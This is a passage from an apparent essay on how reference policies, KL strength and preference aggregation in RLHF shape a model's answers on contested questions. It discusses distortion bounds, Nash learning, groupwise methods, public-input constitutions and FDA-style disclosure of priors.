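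Σ_i s_i KL(π, π_i) = KL(π, π_log) − log N

The last term does not depend on π. Penalising divergence from every group's reference therefore leads to exactly the same optimum as penalising divergence from their logarithmic pool. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this identity and derives the target policy from it:

π_target(y) ∝ π_log(y) exp(r(y)/β)

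The constant −log N matters if the developer sets a KL budget instead. In the example, N is 0.37, so every policy's average divergence from the two references is at least −log N, or about one nat. No policy would meet a budget of half a nat.

Reversing the two distributions in each divergence gives the linear pool instead, because π_lin is the policy π that minimises Σ_i s_i KL(π_i, π). Supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence of this kind, so a developer who merges the two groups' example answers into one dataset and fine-tunes on it is aiming at the linear pool. A colleague who trains a model for each group and penalises divergence from both is aiming at the logarithmic pool, though both may think they are just including everyone.

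*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* presents using several references as a possible way to broaden a model's perspective and reduce bias. The worked example gives some reason to doubt this. Pooling the references logarithmically changes little where they agree, and where they conflict it mostly keeps what is not improbable under any of them.

### Rewards before or after pooling

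Suppose 80% of raters prefer the supportive answer to either of the others and have no preference between those two. At β = 1, the target policy multiplies the supportive answer's odds by 4. The developer could pool the references and then train on this reward, or train a separate model from each reference and pool the results.

| Pool | Order | Support | Both sides | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
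| Linear | Pool, then train | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Linear | Train, then pool | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Logarithmic | Either | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the references are combined before or after the reward is applied. Multiplying every reference by exp(r/β) also multiplies the pool by exp(r/β), because the shares sum to one. Statisticians call a pool with this property externally Bayesian.

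With the linear pool, training after pooling also moves weight between the groups. The final policy is a mixture of 77% of the first group's separately trained model and 23% of the second's, because the first group's reference already favoured the higher-reward answer. This would be sensible for experts who disagree about a fact, since an expert whose prior fits the evidence better deserves more weight. It is harder to defend when the groups want different things and the developer promised each of them half the conversations. Training the two models separately and pooling them afterwards keeps that promise.

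### No neutral formula

The commuting property is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic pool if the references are beliefs and the reward is evidence about them. But a reference policy is at best partly a belief. When the references express what the groups want, a developer has to choose between giving each group its own answer some of the time, as the linear pool does, and giving everyone an answer that no group strongly rejects, as the logarithmic pool does. Someone who thinks an assistant should never take a side its users find outrageous will like the logarithmic pool's veto, but someone from a small minority may think it ensures that nobody ever hears the minority's view.

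The groups' incentives also differ between the two pools. Suppose the second group exaggerates, reporting a probability of 0.0001 for the supportive answer instead of 0.01 and adding the difference to its own answer. The supportive answer then falls from 24% to 3% under the logarithmic pool, but by only half a percentage point under the linear pool. If the first group does the same in return, the compromise rises to 91% under the logarithmic pool.

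One way to implement the linear pool is to draw a group at random for each conversation and answer from its reference. This resembles a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person at random and does what they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) shows that nobody can gain by misreporting preferences to such a rule in its model of alignment, where people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The guarantee only partly carries over to pooled references. A group that wants its answer in 80% of all conversations, and gets it in 40%, could claim to want it in every conversation and raise the figure to about 50%, though no group can influence more than its own share of conversations.

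The shares are a separate choice, and one camp's good scores on factual questions are no reason to let it decide more of the immigration answers than the other camp.

### Training with several reference models

Research on training with several references has mostly aimed at better performance, not at fairness between groups. The best-known method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), comes from Le and colleagues. They could not solve the problem with several penalties exactly, so they optimised a lower bound, which leads to a third pool:

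π_MRPO(y) ∝ 1 / [s₁/π₁(y) + s₂/π₂(y) + …]

This harmonic pool penalizes disagreement even more heavily. In the immigration example, the model sets out both sides 83% of the time under this pool, compared with 52% under the exact solution. So an approximation made for technical convenience can change how the model answers political questions.

In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested MRPO with seven references from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested a simpler method that adds up a separate DPO loss for each reference. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, used 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF in each run, and measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

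In the original MRPO, each reference's weight on a pair depends on how strongly it favours either response, so a confidently wrong reference gets as much weight as a confidently right one. Wu and Echarghaoui tried several alternatives, and the best overall weighted each reference by its accuracy on separate validation pairs. All of them did better than the original weights on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original method broke down numerically within the first five batches.

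However, ordinary DPO with a single reference did better still. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every method that combined them. On UltraFeedback, only accuracy weighting with separate losses had a higher average than the single references, by a margin that was small compared with the variation between runs. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the separate penalties may pull the model in contradictory directions. They conclude that developers should treat the reference as little more than a check on grammar and coherence, and that the choice of reference hardly matters.

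This is good evidence against combining references to improve a small model's rankings, but the broader conclusion goes too far. Liu and colleagues found that changing the reference could turn an improvement into degenerate output. More importantly, accuracy on preference pairs cannot measure the balance between responses that raters like equally, which is what the reference controls most directly. The seven references were also general-purpose assistants, not policies from groups with opposing views, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining such groups' references would satisfy them.

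### Disagreement under a single reference

Most developers use one reference and let disagreement enter through the ratings, which reward training then combines. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The rule tends to favour answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

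Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much users can lose on average when a developer sees only their comparisons. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to that user's own Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ(η (u(x) − u(y)))

The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature and write it as β. At η = 4.6, a user who gives the better of two responses a utility of 1 and the worse a utility of 0 chooses the worse one 1% of the time.

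The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always produces the best permitted policy. With a KL budget, the comparison is with the best policy within the same budget.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Suppose 19% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 81% give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. At η = 4.6, every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's near-certain choices balance the majority's hesitant ones. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.19, and the others have 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison and there are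 many answers, no method can find the special one. Gölz and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 2.34 at η = 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

### How a KL limit can hurt

With a KL limit, RLHF's worst case can be exponential in η. The proof uses three answers: one that most people like slightly (a), one that a tiny minority loves (b), and one that nearly everyone loves (c).

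| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | e^η / (10 + e^η) | 1/η | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 10 / (10 + e^η) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The minority's share shrinks roughly as 10e^(−η). (A shorter outline of the proof in the same paper leaves out the minus sign.) At η = 8, the minority is 0.33% of users, and the average utilities of a, b and c are 0.125, 0.003 and 0.997. The argument then goes as follows:

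1. The developer collects comparisons in which c appears about e^η times as often as a or b. Nearly everything the reward model learns about a and b therefore comes from comparing them with c.
2. Both nearly always lose to c. At η = 8, b wins 0.37% of the time, mainly because of the minority. The majority likes a better than b, but rejects both so reliably in favour of c that this barely shows, and a wins only 0.26% of the time.
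3. The reward model gives b a higher reward than a, although 73% of users would choose a over b.
4. The reference policy gives a and b almost half each and c a minute probability. A KL budget of one nat is too small to make c common, but moving all of a's probability to b takes only 0.69 nats.
5. RLHF therefore produces b almost every time, when the best policy within the budget would produce a.

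The ratio of the two average utilities is e^η / (10η).

| η | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | Ratio in the proof | Unavoidable distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 37 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 220 | 5.0 |

The constants in the proof were chosen for convenience and don't give the worst case. At η = 4.6, a minority of 3.4% would be enough to give b the higher reward, and the ratio would be about 6. Even so, the exponential growth matters most when people make almost no errors in their choices, and the labellers in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues made far more errors than that.

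The proof also requires an extreme reference policy. Because c is so much better than b, even a small probability of c would bring the average back up. To prevent this at η = 8, the proof sets the reference probability of c below e^(−5,900), even though c appears in most of the comparisons. A single long text can easily be that improbable, but it is hard to believe that a whole kind of answer would be if it were common enough to fill the preference data.

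The lopsided comparisons are more plausible. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often give the same answer in many wordings, and that near-copies can change the rewards of other answers. If other models wrote the responses, a developer could easily have thousands of versions of an answer that the reference policy rarely gives.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of assigning a reward to each response. A policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. The method looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy within the KL budget can beat more than half the time.

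In the three-answer example, the budget leaves a and b as the only serious candidates. Nash learning chooses a because 73% of users prefer it to b. It uses this direct comparison instead of scores that depend mainly on how a and b each fare against c.

The general proof is short. Let U_Nash be the average utility of the equilibrium policy and U_best that of the best policy within the budget. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the best one. Gölz and colleagues also show that, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, its winning share exceeds one half by at most

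η U_Nash / 4 − (σ(η) − ½) U_best

This quantity must therefore be at least zero, and rearranging gives

U_best / U_Nash ≤ η / (4σ(η) − 2)

The right-hand side equals the unavoidable distortion, so no method can have a better worst case. This holds for any reference policy and any KL budget. A corresponding result holds for a KL penalty of any strength.

The guarantee assumes enough data to know how people would judge every pair. In the three-answer example at η = 8, only about one comparison in 4.4 million would be between a and b. Until one occurred, Nash learning would also rely on a guess about that pair. A developer who suspected this gap could ask people to compare a with b, and might then not need a different training method.

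Nash learning does not protect minority views either. If 51% of users reliably prefer the supportive answer on immigration to each of the others, then without a KL limit the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. The linear pool would give it in 51% of conversations and the others in 49%.

### The reply in defence of RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that generates the responses people compare, not from RLHF itself. One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original result, which had left open the case where the two distributions are the same.

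They study RLHF with rewards clipped to fixed limits. Let B be an upper bound on the log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for any response. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, it grows only in proportion to η, as it does for the best possible method.

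The two papers are compatible. In the three-answer proof, the reference probability of c has to be so small that B is at least about 2e^η, so a distortion that grows with ηB can still be exponential in η. The reply shows that this extreme mismatch causes the exponential distortion. If the preference data contained some answers a thousand times as often as the reference would produce them, B would be only 6.9. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

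A practical precaution is therefore to have people compare responses sampled from the reference policy itself. Developers who use a public dataset often compare responses that other models wrote. Small differences per token add up over a long response, so B could be large just because the two models phrase things differently. A bound based on the most extreme response could then greatly exaggerate the danger.

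Drawing responses from the right distribution may not be enough if the developer also controls how they are paired. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any η when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. For example, a developer who always pairs a refusal with an answer is not drawing them independently.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well on average and still do badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to many groups at once. Its method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), uses the fact that many assistants have some information about their users and can tailor their responses accordingly.

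Groups can overlap, since someone may be both over 60 and a parent. Without overlap, a developer could run Nash learning separately for each group, but treating every combination of ten groups separately could require solving more than a thousand training problems. GLHF instead keeps one policy and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted average (a linear pool) of their groups' policies, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. The average stays within the KL budget because each policy does.

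With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, falls to the unavoidable level or below. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL budget allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

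Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and then to measure utility. The six overlapping groups in this test included the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise and having children. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

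| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained reference, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-off group did better with the untrained reference than with Nash learning. Training on everyone's comparisons raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. The reference did much worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were false. Both studies were exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data.

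These simulated users always chose the option they had rated higher, so η was infinite and the theoretical bound gave no guarantee. GLHF still came within about 8% of the best single policy for the worst-off group. At η = 4, the bound for each group is 2.07, but the measured figure for coffee was 1.09, so real preferences caused far less difficulty here than the ones in the proofs.

A lower bound such as the exponential one for RLHF shows that some population would do very badly, but not that any real population resembles it. An upper bound is more useful to a developer because it covers every population that fits the assumptions, but those assumptions are demanding. Everyone must choose with the same reliability, utilities must be comparable between people, and training must reach its optimum. A better worst case also doesn't mean that Nash learning will satisfy a particular set of users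 better than RLHF. To find that out, a developer would have to ask some of those users to rate the two models' answers, as the coffee drinkers rated the coffees.

Average utility is also only one possible aim. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. With only one comparison from each person, a developer cannot tell whether people are indifferent between two answers or sharply divided. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person would be enough.

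GLHF avoids some of these conflicts by giving people different answers. This is clearly an advantage for questions about coffee, but on immigration it could mean telling each camp what it already believes. Halpern and colleagues note that such concerns have led to calls for limits on personalisation. Both camps might rate their own answers highly and still object to what the assistant tells the other.

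## Who should decide, and how a choice can be justified

Before people rate a model's answers, someone has to choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to use their replies. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems already turn people's preferences into collective decisions, often without anyone examining the values involved. Whoever sets the reference policy and the KL strength β makes part of such a decision for other people.

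### Six candidates

Developers know most about what a setting will do. They can train a model with two different settings, compare the results and quickly withdraw a bad choice, and customers will blame them if the choice is bad. But a company gains from answers that keep customers and avoid scandal, which may not be the answers people need. Its staff are also a narrow group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the values models express reflect only a limited part of society.

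Experts have a strong claim to decide questions of fact in their subject. A nurse knows things about chest pain that developers and callers don't, and hospital records can show when the nurse is wrong. But nurses have no special authority on which errors are acceptable, and they have a stake in that decision if they must treat the extra patients.

Annotators, the people hired to compare responses, already influence the reward. They judge actual answers, which is easier than judging abstractions. But developers rarely choose them to represent anyone, and usually treat them as interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues point out that when several annotators judge the same responses, many developers also keep only the majority's choice before training, which hides how divided the annotators were.

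A model's answers affect its users, and developers can reach users in large numbers. Anthropic reports interviewing 81,000 users of its Claude models with an automated tool. The main argument against leaving the choice to users is that the answers can also harm other people. For example, a user may be pleased with a persuasive political message that a campaign then sends to thousands of voters. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes asking about 1,000 people how its models should behave, and acknowledges that they judged single prompts without necessarily considering such effects.

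The wider public includes people whom a model affects even if they never use it, such as immigrants whom users ask about. A representative sample gives some of them a say. But most of those sampled will never have thought about the question, so whoever words it has much power over the result.

Regulators, unlike surveys, can compel a developer to answer. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, argues that some questions, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets, belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. This is convincing for bombing but much less so for a model's political stances, because a government that decided how often an assistant should support its own immigration policy would have a worse conflict of interest than any company.

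### Experts for beliefs, affected people for tolerances

An attractive compromise is to ask experts what is true and affected people which errors they would accept. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) similarly aims to integrate public will with expert intelligence. The KL strength is a good test of the idea because it depends on both kinds of judgement. In the simple model given earlier, β = β₀/w, where w measures how far the reward can be trusted and β₀ is the KL strength someone would choose if the reward were exact. If callers settle on a β₀ of 0.5 and experts estimate w at 0.5, the developer sets β to 1.

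The first difficulty is that w depends on the tolerance β₀. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference, and β₀ helps determine how far it moves. Suppose experts put w at 0.8 if the policy stays within half a nat of the reference, and at 0.4 beyond that. In the immigration example with rewards of 1, 2 and 2, a cautious β₀ of 1 gives β = 1.25 and a divergence of only 0.08 nats, so 0.8 applies. A β₀ of 0.1 gives β = 0.125 and a divergence of 1.2 nats, which is outside the range for which the experts gave 0.8. Using 0.4 instead raises β to 0.25. The experts therefore cannot settle on w until they know β₀.

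Tolerances can also contain beliefs. Suppose two callers are asked how large a majority should cancel nine-to-one reference odds. One says 75%, which makes β₀ 0.5. The other feels the same about errors but distrusts surveys, and says 90%, which makes β₀ 1. If the developer then divides by w = 0.5, the second caller's distrust is counted twice and β is 2. The model would then treat the two responses equally only if the measured majority were almost 99%. A facilitator could catch this by asking callers to explain their figures.

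Measuring w also requires a decision about whose judgments count as true. It might be 0.8 if nurses give the fresh ratings and 0.4 if callers do, because callers value reassurance that the nurses consider useless. With β₀ at 0.5, β would be 0.625 using the nurses' ratings or 1.25 using the callers'. More data would not settle which estimate to use, since both could accurately describe the people who gave the ratings.

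The division of labour therefore works better if experts first show people the consequences of several tolerances, people choose among them, and the experts then revise their estimate. It works poorly if each group only supplies a number. It is also better suited to narrow questions, such as when the helpline should send a caller to hospital, than to setting β as a whole.

### What developers disclose

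Some reports on open models disclose the settings. The Jais 2 report gives β, and the GLM-5 report shows that its objective for training agents has no reference term. If developers also release the checkpoint from before preference training, outsiders can sample replies from it and from the final model and compare their stances.

A published β still doesn't show whether anyone considered how other values would have changed the model's answers on immigration.

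The leading laboratories publish a great deal about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a set of values and rules for its models, in 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and as something the public can criticise. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and describes its own role in training as crucial. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that this role includes producing synthetic data and ranking responses.

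A constitution may change the reference policy through synthetic data, and the reward weighed against the KL penalty through rankings. But readers cannot work out from a description of good conduct which model served as the reference, or how strong a preference had to be to override it.

The constitution partly identifies who decided. It names two lead authors and three other people, credits "several Claude models, and many other contributors", and acknowledges external reviewers. Crediting the models is candid, and their involvement means that preferences Anthropic trained into earlier versions of Claude may have influenced the text that trains later ones.

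*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic has put itself at the top of the hierarchy Claude answers to, and that a constitution as thorough as Claude's makes open questions look settled. The first objection is accurate. The second applies more strongly to an undisclosed reference policy, because people can at least read a constitution and dispute it.

### What the public-input exercises asked

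Huang and colleagues went furthest in letting the public direct a model's training. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

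They then sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. They took the highest-scoring statements, stopping at 95 distinct ideas to match the length of Anthropic's constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

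Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback data, the random seeds and the hyperparameters. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. Keeping these settings fixed was good experimental practice, but it meant participants could not affect the KL strength. The moderators removed proposals that a constitution could not implement, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. They would presumably have removed a request for a weaker KL penalty too.

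The public may have influenced the reference policy indirectly. Both models were trained with Constitutional AI, in which a model first revises its own answers using the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions before reinforcement learning begins. The principles can therefore shape the model that reinforcement learning starts from, although nobody asked participants what that model should be like.

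OpenAI asked people about examples instead of rules. Participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each prompt. A model wrote three of the responses to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilots that also involved around 1,000 people.

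OpenAI does not describe asking the people who ranked responses how often the model should give each one, or how much agreement it should take to change existing behaviour. Their rankings cannot answer either question. For example, someone who ranks a supportive reply first and a neutral one second may want the model to give the neutral reply half the time or never.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the concern that the collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this danger, since a statement that 60% of each group supported would have scored only 0.36 and failed. The greater problem is that statements that failed were left out. OpenAI likewise focused on preferences its participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. The reference policy matters most where raters are evenly split, so both exercises gave people the most influence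 where the choice of reference usually matters least.

One result from Huang and colleagues fits this account. Participants agreed that the model should be impartial, and the public model declined to answer political questions more often. Its answers resembled every political group's views less, by two to three percentage points, but the difference between its match with conservatives and with liberals did not measurably change. We would expect this if the balance came from training that both models shared, though one test of two models is weak evidence.

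### How the US drug regulator treats priors

Anthropic found in a survey that Americans broadly want accountability from AI companies. Drug regulation offers an example of what accountability for a prior could involve. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, for companies that want to rely on Bayesian methods in testing a drug. The guidance is not binding, but it shows what the agency expects.

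A prior lets a company use earlier evidence in a new trial. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infection, combined a late-stage trial with data from a smaller one in this way, and FDA approved the product in 2022. The danger is that a company will choose whichever earlier evidence flatters its drug. FDA therefore asks companies to do the following:

- fix the prior before the trial and justify each assumption behind it
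- describe the sources they left out as well as those they used, including evidence that the drug may not work
- simulate what would happen if the new data conflicted with the prior
- measure how much the prior influences the result
- repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report what changes

Expert elicitation is optional under FDA guidance. The FDA says it may help in deciding how much earlier evidence to use, and that companies should consult the agency first and fix their method in advance. The guidance does not specifically require a record of each expert's answers.

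The hardest decision is often how much weight to give old evidence. If a company used results from adults at full strength in a trial on children, those results could satisfy the usual test of success before any child had taken the drug. One remedy is to raise the prior to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps all the evidence and 0 discards it. The KL strength, β, works similarly when raters' preferences compete with the reference policy's odds. At β = 1 those odds count in full, and at β = 0.5 only their square root counts. The analogy fails when raters are indifferent, because the tuned policy then keeps the reference's odds in full at any positive β.

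Drug trials also separate the probability of a conclusion from the decision about whether that probability is high enough to act on, while β combines the two in one number. The prior and the data might give a probability of 98% that a drug works. Someone then has to decide whether a 2% chance of an ineffective drug is small enough, and the FDA allows that decision to take account of how bad each kind of mistake would be. A critic can therefore accept the probability and dispute the threshold, whereas someone who objects to β = 0.1 can't tell which of the two to dispute.

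The comparison is weaker when no fact could show that a prior is right, such as a prior about how often an assistant should take a side on immigration. Developers can still borrow the practice of showing what would have happened under other reasonable choices.

### A record for a preference-trained model

The following equivalents are a proposal, not an existing standard.

| For a drug trial | For a preference-trained model |
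|---|---|
| Prior fixed and justified in advance | Reference policy, candidate values of β and the rule for choosing between them, fixed before the final evaluation |
| Evidence used and left out | Who or what wrote the fine-tuning answers, and which other references the developer rejected |
| Simulated conflict between prior and data | Cases where the reference makes the raters' choice very unlikely |
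| Results under other priors | Behaviour under two or three other references and values of β |
| Elicitation method fixed in advance | The questions, who answered them, their separate answers and any remaining disagreement |

The record should begin with why the developer chose the reference policy, because different reasons require different tests. A developer who says the policy imitates experienced nurses should compare its answers with what nurses did on calls left out of its training data. A developer who says it only keeps training stable has given no reason to trust its answers, and should check them separately.

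Developers who tune β can commit in advance to a rule for choosing it, without naming a value. For example, they could agree to choose the model with the lowest total harm on a helpline test, counting each missed emergency as 20 wasted journeys. People can then debate this weighting before anyone knows which model the rule will select.

Comparing alternatives is the most useful part, and the comparison has to cover both the reference and β. The table below gives the optimal policy in the immigration example, where raters prefer an answer favoring either side to a neutral one by one unit of reward. The balanced reference keeps the same share of neutral answers but divides the rest equally between the two sides.

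| Reference | β | Neutral | Supportive | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Current | 0.5 | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Balanced | 1 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 24% | 38% | 38% |

A developer who varied only β would conclude that the choice affects how often the model is neutral, and would miss the two-to-one balance. The full table shows two decisions, which different people might reasonably make.

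It also answers part of Nyrup's doubt about disclosing values after the fact. Users can do little if they learn only that β was 0.5, but the table shows them what they would have had under another choice, so they can object to something specific.

The account of who disagreed should include their reasons, which the record of the 2014 health-care workshop lacked. Suppose three of ten respondents reject the balanced reference because they think an assistant should follow the weight of economic evidence instead of treating the sides equally. If their reason is recorded, a later team can check whether the evidence has changed, rather than having to start again knowing only that the group chose balance.

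### Objections

Drug companies have already complained that such rules are burdensome. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that two industry groups warned that the demands for justification and documentation could deter companies from using Bayesian methods. One added that a prior designed to contain little information leaves little to justify. The drug company EMD Serono suggested different levels of documentation for different cases.

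The last suggestion suits language models. A model that only solves checkable arithmetic problems might need one sentence on its reference, while a medical helpline might need the full record. Developers also already spend much of the money required. Anyone who tunes β has trained several models, and only needs to measure their stances before deleting them. Testing other references costs more, but a developer can estimate their effect without training by sampling replies from each and weighting every reply by exp(reward/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few replies then carry nearly all the weight. Training may also stop far from the optimum that the weighting estimates. The estimate would still reveal an imbalance like the one in the table.

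The industry's complaint points to a subtler risk, that some developers would drop the KL penalty to avoid the paperwork if only those with an explicit reference had to justify it. Their models would still inherit habits from the starting model. Ji makes a similar point about conventional trials, which also rest on earlier beliefs, such as how large an effect to look for. Writing a prior down lets people criticize it, which they cannot do with a hidden assumption. Any rule should therefore cover the starting model and the decision about when to stop training, whether or not the developer uses a KL penalty.

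Developers have a good commercial reason to withhold some of the record, because a reference checkpoint or a fine-tuning dataset may be very valuable to a competitor. Drug companies face the same problem, and Al-Faruque reports a health policy institute's warning that they cannot always hand over complete datasets or algorithms. But the table of stances reveals neither the checkpoint nor the dataset, so a developer could publish the table and show the rest to an auditor, as drug companies submit their plans to FDA. The public would have to trust the auditor, which is better than having to trust the developer alone.

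Precise figures could also make a guess seem more reliable than it is. For the respondent whose rounded answer put β between 0.44 and 0.56, the neutral share in the immigration example runs from 19% to 28%. Readers would learn more from that range than from the single figure of 24%, and they could see whether the imprecision matters. If people would object to 28% but not to 19%, the facilitator needs to ask more questions.

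Evidence is mixed on whether the public knows enough to take part. In pilots for the collective constitution, people who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed rules outside its scope. Huang and colleagues got such poor data from people unfamiliar with generative AI that they excluded this group from the main study. The exclusion is a drawback, since someone who has never heard of a chatbot can still lose a job or a benefit because of one. However, the remaining participants produced a usable constitution, and OpenAI's participants ranked responses and explained their choices without reading the whole Model Spec. People can say whether an assistant should support one side twice as often as the other without understanding KL divergence.

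The most serious objection is that developers should spend the effort on better reward data or clearer principles instead. This is right for most behaviour, because clear preferences outweigh the reference when β is small. Halpern and colleagues find that a weak penalty can also turn small errors in combining people's judgments into large changes in behaviour, which is another reason to improve those judgments. People can also read principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can debate a written constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. The lower bias of the publicly directed model shows that changing the text can change the model.

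But better ratings don't break ties, and principles often don't either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. An instruction to be as unbiased as possible could mean giving both sides equal time, summarizing the evidence or staying silent. When a principle is more specific, such as a rule that an assistant should treat two parties alike, the developer can test the reference policy against it and correct the policy before preference training.
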